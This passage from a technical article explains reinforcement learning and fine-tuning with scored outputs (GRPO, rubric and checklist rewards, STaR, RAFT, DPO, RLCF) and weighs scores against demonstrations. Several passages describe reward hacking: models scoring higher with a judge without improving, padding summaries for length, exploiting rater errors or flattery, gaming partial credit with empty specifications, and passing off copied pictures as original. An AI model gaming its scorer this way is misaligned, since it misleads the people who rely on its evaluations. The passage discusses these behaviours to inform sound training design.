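4. Every token in answer $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$.
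5. An update to the weights raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others, subject to the KL penalty and a limit called clipping.

Clipping limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With a typical setting of 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more likely than when the model sampled it, and a token in a bad answer stops once it is 20% less likely. Clipping only matters when developers make several updates from the same answers. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect because no probabilities had changed before that update.

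### Four answers to one question

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the model writes four answers. Each answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of 2.0.

| Answer | Criteria met | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Effect on the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.16 | Strong push up |
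| B | First and second | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.81 | Weaker push up |
| C | Third only | 0.15 | −0.35 | −0.81 | Weaker push down |
| D | None | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.16 | Strong push down |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage of answer A is 0.5 / 0.43 = 1.16. This number multiplies the gradient. How much more likely A becomes also depends on the learning rate, which was one millionth in *DeepSeekMath*, and on the other inputs in the batch. The advantages give A a push about 1.4 times as strong as B's.

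Answer C loses probability even though it meets a criterion, because it scores below its group's average. If the other three answers in its group were like D, C would have an advantage of 1.73, and training would make it more likely. A weak model can therefore learn from weak answers, and the average that an answer must beat rises as the model improves.

That 1.73 is also, oddly, larger than the 1.16 for a perfect answer. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences, so a gap of 0.15 can have as much influence as a gap of 1. If four answers are about equally good and the judge happens to give one of them an extra 0.01, that answer also gets 1.73. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that noisy scores do the most damage when the rewards in a group are nearly identical. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) write in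 *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that one variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division to correct a related bias in how questions of different difficulty affect training. Without the division, the four advantages in the table would be 0.5, 0.35, −0.35 and −0.5.

The group mean also slightly breaks the rule that a baseline can't depend on the sampled output, since each answer's score contributes to the mean. Bhattarai and colleagues avoid this by comparing each answer's score with the mean of the others, which in this example would multiply every advantage by 4/3.

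GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If answer A contains a false sentence that the rubric missed, that sentence becomes more likely along with the rest. Sentences that lower the score appear more often in bad answers than in good ones, so training on many groups can correct for this, but it takes a lot of samples. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of the model's reasoning, so that each token gets the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones.

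### Inputs that give no signal

If all four answers had scored 0.85, every score would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the GRPO gradient is then zero, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the weights. This holds whether the answers are all perfect or all worthless.

This happens often with all-or-nothing scores. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that all $G$ attempts get the same score is:

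$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Bansal and colleagues calculate that with $p$ = 0.1 and eight answers per group, 43% of groups give no signal. The figure is under 1% with $p$ = 0.5 and 92% with $p$ = 0.01. Sampling 64 answers instead of eight reduces the 43% to about 0.1% but requires generating eight times as many answers per group. A method called DAPO instead discards groups whose answers all get the same score and keeps sampling until the batch contains enough groups with mixed scores.

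Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, measured the problem while training a model to rewrite search queries. The reward was 1 if the search results included a passage with the answer and 0 if they didn't. Rewards varied within only 6.5% of groups. All eight rewrites failed in about 18% of groups and presumably all succeeded in the remaining three quarters or so. Easy questions therefore seem to have wasted more computation than hard ones, although the paper emphasises the hard ones.

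A model that never succeeds is a harder problem because resampling doesn't help. According to OpenAI's guide, the method can't improve a model with a 0% success rate. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied such a case by giving a small model a puzzle in which ten paths of ten nodes lead out from a central point. The model had to find the path that ends at a given node. It never succeeded, and ordinary RL didn't improve it.

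They then tried three methods intended for sparse rewards, and all three failed. Two of the methods reward each reasoning step according to how much it raises the chance of eventually succeeding. When the model never succeeds, that chance is zero before and after every step, so the step rewards are zero too. Estimating progress with a stronger model that could solve the puzzle produced non-zero rewards for about half the steps, but the model in training still didn't learn. Its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

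Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of easier puzzles with five paths of five nodes, and the model eventually learned to solve the original ten-path puzzles with no change to the algorithm. The easier puzzles had to require the same skill as the original ones. When they had two paths of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. When they had five paths of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither strategy helped with the ten-path puzzles.

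### Partial credit

Suppose the rubric in the four-answer example gave a point only for meeting all three criteria. Answer A would have an advantage of 1.73 and the other three would each have −0.58, so training would discourage B, which is nearly perfect, as much as D. If the model hadn't written A, all the scores would be zero and it would learn nothing from them. With partial credit, B, C and D would have advantages of 1.39, −0.49 and −0.90 in a group without A, so training would move the model towards answers like B.

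Using several criteria can also reduce the effect of a judge's random errors. If the errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, Bhattarai and colleagues show that a weighted rubric averages them out as well as $W^2 / \sum_j w_j^2$ equally weighted criteria would, where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $W$ is the total weight. For weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, this is 4 / 1.58, or about 2.5. A bias that affects all the criteria doesn't average out.

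To test rubric rewards in practice, Bhattarai and colleagues used a language model to turn about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with 64 questions and 32 answers to each question at every step. On questions kept out of training, the average rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Scores also rose on four public tests of reasoning:

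| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder subset of GPQA) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The public tests are stronger evidence than the held-out questions, because the same judge scored the held-out questions and the training answers, and a model could learn to score higher with that judge without giving better answers. Even so, the starting GPQA scores are about what guessing among four options would give, so part of the gain could come from learning to answer in the expected format. The experiment was also a single run, with no comparison run using all-or-nothing scores. It is good evidence that a model can learn from rubric scores through RL, but not that partial credit caused the gains.

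Bansal and colleagues trained the same query-rewriting model with different rewards and kept everything else fixed. One graded reward gave more credit when passages containing the answer appeared higher in the results, and less if the rewrite dropped the question's key words. Another combined that reward with a rubric based on experts' judgments of about 100 rewrites.

| Training reward | Groups with varying rewards | Answer found in top three results |
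|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | – | 71.9% |
| Binary | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search results and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The model trained with the binary reward scored about the same as one given only a few examples in its prompt, which scored 67.9%. Grading the search results added four points, but that only matched a system that didn't rewrite the questions. The model may have learned to leave the questions mostly unchanged, which this reward favours. Only the version with the rubric did better than no rewriting. More varied scores gave the algorithm something to learn from, but what it learned depended on what the scores measured.

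Huang and colleagues awarded partial credit in stages. A specification earned 0.05 if the software could extract it from the model's output, another 0.15 if it compiled and another 0.30 if the verifier accepted it. The last 0.50 depended on the share of wrong program results it ruled out. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, one specification required only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list, so it would allow 100 as the answer for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. That specification ruled out one of four wrong results and earned 0.625 in total. A stricter one, which also required the result to be in the list, ruled out three and earned 0.875.

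A comparison model had a pass-or-fail final stage, which checked whether the specification was at least as strong as a reference. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with graded rewards passed this check 5.9% of the time, while the model trained directly on the check passed 3.0% of the time. Grading isn't the only possible explanation for the difference, because the two final stages also measure different things.

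Partial credit can also make a bad answer score higher than a serious attempt. A specification that consists only of "true" is always valid, so it would score 0.50 for the first three stages, while an ambitious specification that fails verification gets 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore gave such empty specifications zero.

### Learning from a hidden scoring function

The policy gradient algorithm uses the score of each answer and the probability the model assigned to it, so the model doesn't need access to the scoring function. In the experiment by Bhattarai and colleagues, the judge received the source passage and the rubric, while the model received only the question and had to answer from what it had already learned.

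The model therefore has to infer from the input what is likely to score well. If the rubrics for technical questions often reward stating the limits of a result, answers that do so will usually have positive advantages, and the model will start to state limits even when answering questions it wasn't trained on. A criterion is much harder to learn if nothing in the input suggests it. The testosterone question had this problem because its rubric required an exact figure from one particular guideline.

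When similar inputs have different scoring functions, the model learns to maximise the average score. Suppose many users send the same request for a summary, but 60% of the rubrics reward brevity and 40% reward detail. If a short summary scores 1 under the brevity rubrics and 0 under the detail rubrics, and a long one does the reverse, short summaries average 0.6 and long ones 0.4, so training will favour short summaries for everyone. A medium-length summary that scores 0.7 under both rubrics would beat either. To give each user the kind of summary their rubric rewards, the model would need a clue in the input, such as the purpose of the summary or the criteria themselves.

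## Can scored examples be used in supervised fine-tuning?

SFT trains a model to imitate outputs, so a developer using input-evaluation pairs must first collect outputs, usually by sampling them from a model. The developer can then use the scoring function to select, weight, label or rank them.

The four answers from the GRPO example, which scored 1.00, 0.85, 0.15 and 0, show how these options differ. To compare training methods, *DeepSeekMath* writes their updates in one general form, which Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, also use. Leaving out a division by the answer's length, it is:

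$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\,[\,c(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$$

Here $D$ is the source of the answers, and the coefficient $c$ sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each answer. In ordinary SFT, $c$ is 1 for every answer in the dataset.

| Method | A (1.00) | B (0.85) | C (0.15) | D (0.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the best answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
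| Imitate answers above 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight by score | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Put the score in the input | 1, labelled "1.00" | 1, labelled "0.85" | 1, labelled "0.15" | 1, labelled "0.00" |
| Preference pairs | Beats B, C and D | Beats C and D | Beats D | Beats nothing |
| GRPO, for comparison | 1.16 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −1.16 |

### Imitating the best answers

The simplest method keeps the highest-scoring answers and applies the usual SFT loss to them. If $K$ is the set of answers kept, the loss is:

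$$L = -\sum_{y \in K} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The idea comes from expert iteration, an RL technique in which an apprentice model imitates a slower expert and then takes the expert's place. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted it to language models, using a check on the final answer as the expert. They had GPT-J write out its reasoning for questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the new model. The final model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. This was 12.5 points higher than GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly, and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

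Questions that the model never answered correctly added nothing to the training data, so progress eventually stopped. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that led to it, and deleting the hint before training. This only works if someone knows the answer, so a test suite isn't enough, because it can reject a wrong program but doesn't contain a correct one.

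A year later, *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model for the selection. The model writes several answers to each prompt, trains on the one with the highest score, and repeats the process. Only the ranking matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Sampling and training are separate steps, so only one model needs to be in memory at a time, whereas PPO typically needs four. But the method always keeps one answer per prompt, even if all of them are bad. If C were sampled alongside three answers like D, the model would train on C just as it would on A.

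Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, added a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{y \in K} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

*SuperHF* tried many settings for both its method and RLHF with PPO. The reward rose in 85.4% of the SuperHF runs but in 15.0% of the PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs broke down completely. These figures reflect how hard PPO was to set up in 2023 as much as the merits of imitation. *Agent Q* (2024), which trained AI agents, reports that its own filtered fine-tuning baselines mostly did worse than RL, in line with earlier results on reasoning.

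Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved how much imitation can gain in one simple case. A model writes two answers to each question, a judge picks one, and the model trains on the winners. If training succeeds completely, the new model's answers beat the old model's with this probability:

$$0.5 + 2V$$

$V$ measures how much the old model's answers vary in their chance of beating another of its answers. Suppose the old model writes A, B, C and D equally often, with A scoring highest and D lowest. If the higher score always wins and a tie counts as half a win, the four chances are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, so $V$ is 0.078 and the new model beats the old one 65.6% of the time. A model that always wrote A would win 87.5% of the time. Stricter selection narrows that gap, but no selection helps if all the answers are equally good.

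Today developers often use this method to prepare a model for RL. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), developers of AI research agents commonly use SFT as a "cold start" before online RL. They train the model on successful attempts by a stronger model, such as GPT-5, or on its own answers over several rounds.

### Weighting answers by their scores

Choosing only the best answer throws away B, which is nearly as good as A. A developer can instead keep every answer and multiply its loss by its score:

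$$L = -\sum_i s(y_i)\, \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Robotics researchers were using this approach, called reward-weighted regression, by 2007. The four answers' scores add up to 2.0, so a model that fits the weighted data perfectly writes A 50% of the time, B 42.5%, C 7.5% and D never. Its average score is 0.87, compared with 0.5 if it wrote all four equally often. C becomes rarer despite its small positive weight, because A and B have much larger weights.

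Adding the same number to every score preserves their ranking but changes their relative weights. Adding 10, for example, would make the weights 11, 10.85, 10.15 and 10, and the model would write all four answers almost equally often. Scores from a reward model have no natural zero, so they need adjusting before they can serve as weights.

Negative weights would teach the model what to avoid, but they are dangerous with stored answers. The logarithm of D's probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training can keep improving the objective by making D rarer, even as everything else gets worse. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing negative examples as a simple way to prevent the model from failing catastrophically. RL on fresh samples has less of this problem because the model soon stops writing D.

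*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) weights examples by copying them, with one copy for each quality threshold that an example exceeds. With thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the dataset would contain three copies of A, two of B, one of C and none of D. On a simulated kitchen task for a robot arm, this raised the average result from 45.6 with plain SFT to 58.2. On simulated walking tasks with data from expert controllers, it made almost no difference, presumably because the examples were all good.

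A more recent method weights the questions instead. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) multiplies the loss on a correct answer by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's current chance of solving the question. A question the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1, and one it solves 10% of the time gets 0.9, whereas plain SFT weights them equally.

### A lower bound on the RL objective

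Qin and Springenberg show that fine-tuning on selected or weighted examples maximises a lower bound on the RL objective, the model's average score. They build on older results from RL theory.

Suppose the stored answers came from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the model before training. Importance sampling rewrites the average score of the model in training as an average over those answers:

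$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, s(y)\right]$$

This requires that the reference policy could have produced any answer that the new model might write. Next comes an inequality that holds for every positive number $u$:

$$u \geq 1 + \log u$$

Applying it to the ratio of probabilities, with scores that are never negative, gives:

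$$J(\theta) \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\,[\,s(y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,] + \text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, and the rest is the weighted SFT objective. If every score is 0 or 1, wrong answers get zero weight, and the objective becomes ordinary SFT on the correct ones. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the same proof for the exact-match score. SFT raises a lower bound on the average score, so the average itself can still fall during training.

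The two sides of the inequality are equal only when $u = 1$, meaning the trained model gives an answer the same probability as the reference policy did. Their slopes also match there, so the first update on newly sampled answers is a true policy-gradient step, in which a score of 0 has the same effect as deleting the answer. Zelikman and colleagues also describe STaR in terms of policy gradients.

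The bound becomes loose as the model moves away from the reference policy. Once training has made a correct answer ten times as likely, $u$ is 10 but $1 + \log u$ is only 3.3. From then on, making that answer even more likely increases the SFT objective much less than the RL objective.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the drawback of imitating only successful examples with two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right one always does. A reference policy pulls each equally often, so the right lever produces twice as many successes. A model that imitates those successes pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6. It never learns to avoid the left lever because the data no longer contains the failures.

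Sampling again from the trained model helps. In the second round, the successes favour the right lever by 4 to 1, and in the third by 8 to 1, so the average payment rises to 0.90 and then 0.94. This is why RAFT and SuperHF keep collecting new answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that a model trained only on positive examples stays close to the policy that produced them, which limits its progress until it samples again.

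Qin and Springenberg also propose a way to tighten the bound without new samples. Importance-weighted SFT, or iw-SFT, uses this loss:

$$L = -\sum_{y \in K} \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model in training. As the model comes to favour the right-hand lever, successful pulls on that lever get more weight, and the model ends up always choosing it. On long answers, the ratio can become very large, so the method has to limit it.

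Qin and Springenberg tested iw-SFT by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning written by another model. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems. On MATH500, a larger test, iw-SFT scored 94.8% and plain SFT scored 94.4%. They didn't have the other model's probabilities and used the starting model's instead, so the weights weren't quite the ones in the theory. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared iw-SFT with its own method and found that training behaved similarly, but iw-SFT performed worse in the end.

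When the scores come from a reward model, it isn't obvious why fresh samples would help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that turning preference data into a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy doesn't add any. Yet the strongest results come from both training a reward model and sampling from the policy. The benefit is easier to explain with a test suite, because running it on a new program provides information that the stored answers can't.

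### Putting the score in the input

SFT can also learn from bad answers if the input says that they are bad:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \ell(y))$$

The label $\ell(y)$ records the score that $y$ received. The model learns to write A when the label is "1.00" and D when it is "0.00". After training, the user or developer always asks for "1.00".

*Quark* (2022) added reward markers to the model's vocabulary and put one before each prompt. As Mukobi and colleagues explain, the marker shows which quantile the answer's score falls into, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) applied the idea during pretraining. Each sentence or line of the text got a "good" marker if its score reached a threshold and a "bad" one if it didn't. To generate text, the researchers started with the "good" marker and prevented the model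 from producing the "bad" one.

With a single threshold, the "good" examples are the same ones that filtering would keep. A model that learned the labels perfectly would therefore write like one trained on the filtered data, but it could also learn vocabulary and facts from the examples that filtering would remove.

SteerLM, a 2023 method, uses several scores at once, for qualities such as helpfulness and humour. A separate model predicts these scores for existing prompts and responses, and the main model trains on the responses with the scores in its input (*HelpSteer*, 2023). This training doesn't check whether the answers the model generates earn the requested scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this weakness and presents SteerLM 2.0, which samples several answers and uses an additional loss to bring the model closer to the requested scores.

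Relying on existing responses also has drawbacks. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) built its own version of SteerLM and found that the trained model moved far from the SFT model it was meant to improve, while models trained with DPO or the paper's own method stayed close. Asking for a score of 1.00 also may not work if the best answer in the data scored 0.85.

Researchers are still developing this kind of training, but no longer mainly with quality scores. *Steerable by Design* (2026) trains a model from pretraining onward to respond to signals about the concepts in a text, and uses SteerLM-style SFT as a baseline.

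### Turning scores into preference pairs

Scores can also rank answers. The four answers give six pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains on such pairs without a reward model and without sampling during training:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

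Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, as in the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta$ = 0.1, making A twice as likely and D half as likely reduces the loss on that pair to 0.63.

Unlike imitation, DPO uses D, because it trains the model to make D less likely relative to the other answers. But it ignores how far apart the scores are. A beats B by 0.15 and D by 1.00, and the loss treats the two pairs alike. It also treats C as the preferred answer when C is paired with D.

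A falling loss doesn't always mean better answers. Doubling A's probability and leaving D's unchanged reduces the loss by as much as halving A's and quartering D's. In the second case, the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which could be worse than either. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the loss can improve while the model's win rate gets worse, and recommend using the win rate to decide which version of the model to keep.

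They rank RLHF above DPO and DPO above SFT in theory, but the order is reversed for ease of training. In their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, RLHF did much worse than the theory predicted.

Gao and colleagues note that DPO can also run online, where the current model writes new pairs of answers during training and an evaluator ranks them.

### Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback

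*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF) to teach models to follow instructions with many requirements. Despite its name, RLCF trains with DPO on stored pairs.

A checklist is a rubric made of yes-or-no questions about one instruction. The simplest way to make one is to have a model extract it from the instruction, but the researchers found it better to have four models of different sizes answer the instruction first. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then read the answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and rated each item's importance from 0 to 100. In a manual check of 50 instructions, 90% of these checklists kept each item to a single requirement, compared with 68% of those extracted directly. The process produced checklists for 130,000 real requests from users of AI chatbots.

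In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added the same item to every checklist to test whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone.

The rest of the procedure turns the checklists into training pairs:

1. The model to be trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each instruction.
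2. The 72-billion-parameter model judges each response on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the average is the item's score.
3. If a program can check the item exactly, such as whether a word appears, its result counts as 0 or 100 and is averaged with the judge's score.
4. The response's total is the average of its item scores, weighted by importance.
5. Only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item go into training, with the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

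One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program that checked for Spanish passed both, so the judge was needed to tell them apart.

The experiment compared RLCF with two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the judge without checklists. Each method selected the pairs for the same DPO training. Another model was trained by SFT on answers written by the 72-billion-parameter model.

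| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| SFT on the larger model's answers | 66.9 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| DPO with Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| DPO with ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| DPO with the judge alone | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| DPO with checklists (RLCF) | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

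The first three benchmarks test whether responses meet stated requirements, and the last two measure general quality. RLCF was the only method that improved on all five, but Skywork scored higher than RLCF on both general tests. RLCF's gain on IFEval shrinks to 0.1 points (from 72.5 to 72.6) under the benchmark's stricter scoring.

The comparison with the judge alone is the most informative because RLCF and the judge used the same 72-billion-parameter model, while the reward models were much smaller. Programs account for only part of the difference. Without them, RLCF scored 73.8 on FollowBench, compared with 70.3 for the judge alone.

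Skywork was better than the checklists at predicting which of two responses people prefer. On the harder chat examples in RewardBench, a test of this ability, Skywork scored 89.9 and the checklists scored 80.7. So accuracy at predicting preferences is a poor guide to how well a scoring function will work in training. On safety examples, Skywork scored 93.0 and the checklists scored 71.4, and the researchers warn that RLCF is not a substitute for safety training.

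RLCF did less well with a model that had no earlier instruction training. On FollowBench, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.7 after RLCF and 55.8 after ordinary SFT on chatbot conversations. The later conference version of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports improvements for two other instruction-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using responses those models hadn't written.

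Scoring the responses took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while DPO took about three. Using five judgments per item instead of 25 cut the scoring time to 40 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. The researchers did not try the checklists with a policy-gradient method such as GRPO, so their results compare ways of choosing pairs but don't show whether DPO is the best use of the scores.

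## When is a score better training data than a correct answer?

A score is usually the better training signal when the model already succeeds some of the time and checking an answer is easier than writing one. A correct answer is more useful when the model almost never succeeds, or when the scoring function has flaws that the model would learn to exploit. Developers often have both, and some of the best results come from using a correct answer to compute the score.

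### Judging what nobody can demonstrate

A demonstration shows one good output, and SFT moves probability away from others even if they are equally good. A demonstration also doesn't show which mistakes matter most. If an expert always builds block towers that are both tall and stable, the demonstrations don't show whether a learner that can't manage both should give up height or stability. A scoring function settles this because it scores every possible tower.

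People can also judge things that they can't do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train AI systems on such tasks, including a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. People have no experience of moving a body like that, but they can see whether it does a backflip.

The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. People typically answered in three to five seconds. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the researchers used RL to train the robot to raise the predicted reward. As the robot improved, they asked people to compare new clips, which they chose because several copies of the reward model disagreed about them.

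According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice and about 900 judgments, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

Demonstrations can still help with such a task. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) trained a network to measure how similar the robot's behaviour was to a video of a backflip, and used that measure to guide RL. With 350 human annotations for each method, this robot did one more backflip than one trained on preferences alone. The video doesn't show what forces to apply at each joint, so it couldn't be a ground-truth output, but it was useful as a reference for scoring.

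Training on scores can also make a model better than the people who wrote its demonstrations. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only by SFT. People also preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset, which a perfect imitator could only have equalled. Some of this advantage came from length, because the judges liked longer summaries and the models learned to write up to the limit. The preference shrank when OpenAI controlled for length.

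### When the model can't copy the expert

*Against mimicry*, an Arbital post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does.

The robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The person never stacks slowly, so any slow stacking makes the KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's infinite. If the robot always fails, the divergence is only $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3. Training on a scoring function that gives 1 for a standing tower and 0 for a collapsed one would instead teach the robot to stack slowly, which is what the person wants.

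A language model can always copy an expert's words, but a small model trained on proofs that are too hard for it may learn to write in the style of a proof without learning to get the steps right. A score can reward the model for using a longer method that it can carry out.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes making the demonstrations easier to copy. A person and an AI both attempt the task, and a second AI guesses who produced each attempt. The AI tries to look like the person, and the person has to complete the task while looking as much like the AI as possible. The person in the block example would therefore slow down. This works only if both can do the task in the same way, so a person who can only walk couldn't teach a robot that can only crawl to cross a room.

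STaR and similar methods avoid the mismatch with less compute by having the model write its own demonstrations. But they need a scoring function to choose which ones to keep.

### The case for demonstrations

Christiano also says imitation is attractive because a perfect copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do. Roger Dearnaley makes a related argument in *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a 2025 post about training models to have good values. He calls RL inherently adversarial because the learner benefits from any output that the rater scores too highly. Even a rater that is right about almost every output can fail, since training pushes the model towards the outputs the rater gets wrong.

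SFT doesn't search for errors in this way. If 99% of the examples show good behaviour and 1% show bad behaviour, Dearnaley expects a capable model to behave well about 99% of the time in similar situations. But if RL gives good answers a score of 1 and mistakenly gives a rare kind of bad answer 1.2, the model earns the highest average reward by always giving the bad answer, however rare it was at the start.

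Dearnaley thinks that even 90% reliability could be enough, because developers can have several models vote. Three models that are each right 90% of the time would produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time if their errors were independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

His argument has a few weaknesses. Somebody has to select the demonstrations, and for a large dataset that means using a classifier, which will overrate some of the examples it selects. If the people or models choosing the examples rate flattery highly, the dataset will contain flattery. Repeatedly sampling from the model, filtering and fine-tuning also comes close to RL, as Qin and Springenberg's lower bound shows, so it brings back much of the pressure to exploit errors.

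Dearnaley's distinction between online and offline training still matters, though. In offline training, the rater only has to be reliable on a stored set of answers, while in online RL it has to be reliable on whatever the model learns to write.

Another weakness of the argument is that some scoring functions have almost no errors to exploit. A program that checks formal proofs is a much safer reward than a person's opinion of whether advice is wise, so the argument is stronger for values than for mathematics. Demonstrations may also not exist for the tasks that matter most, such as solving an unsolved problem.

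The usual argument for scores assumes that judging is easier than producing, but Christiano gives a counterexample. An AI system asked for an original picture might make small changes to an existing one. It needs only one picture to do this, but a judge might have to search every existing picture to catch it. Training on pictures known to be original avoids that search, although the resulting model might still copy from its training data.

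### How much information an example contains

A score says very little about an output. A right-or-wrong score contains at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail score provides an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of passing, $p$, is 0.5. This falls to 0.47 bits when $p$ = 0.1 and 0.08 bits when $p$ = 0.01, because failure is then almost certain. A score with ten possible values provides at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

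A demonstration contains far more information than a right-or-wrong score. In the earlier example, the model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 30%. Each token contains $-\log_2 0.3$, or about 1.74 bits, so the answer contains about 174 bits. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would need more than 2,000 right-or-wrong scores to receive as much information.

But most of those 174 bits may not be useful. Suppose a quarter of the model's answers are already correct. Narrowing its answers down to the correct ones takes $\log_2 4$ = 2 bits. The other 172 bits identify which correct answer the expert happened to write, including the choice of words, and SFT trains the model on those bits too.

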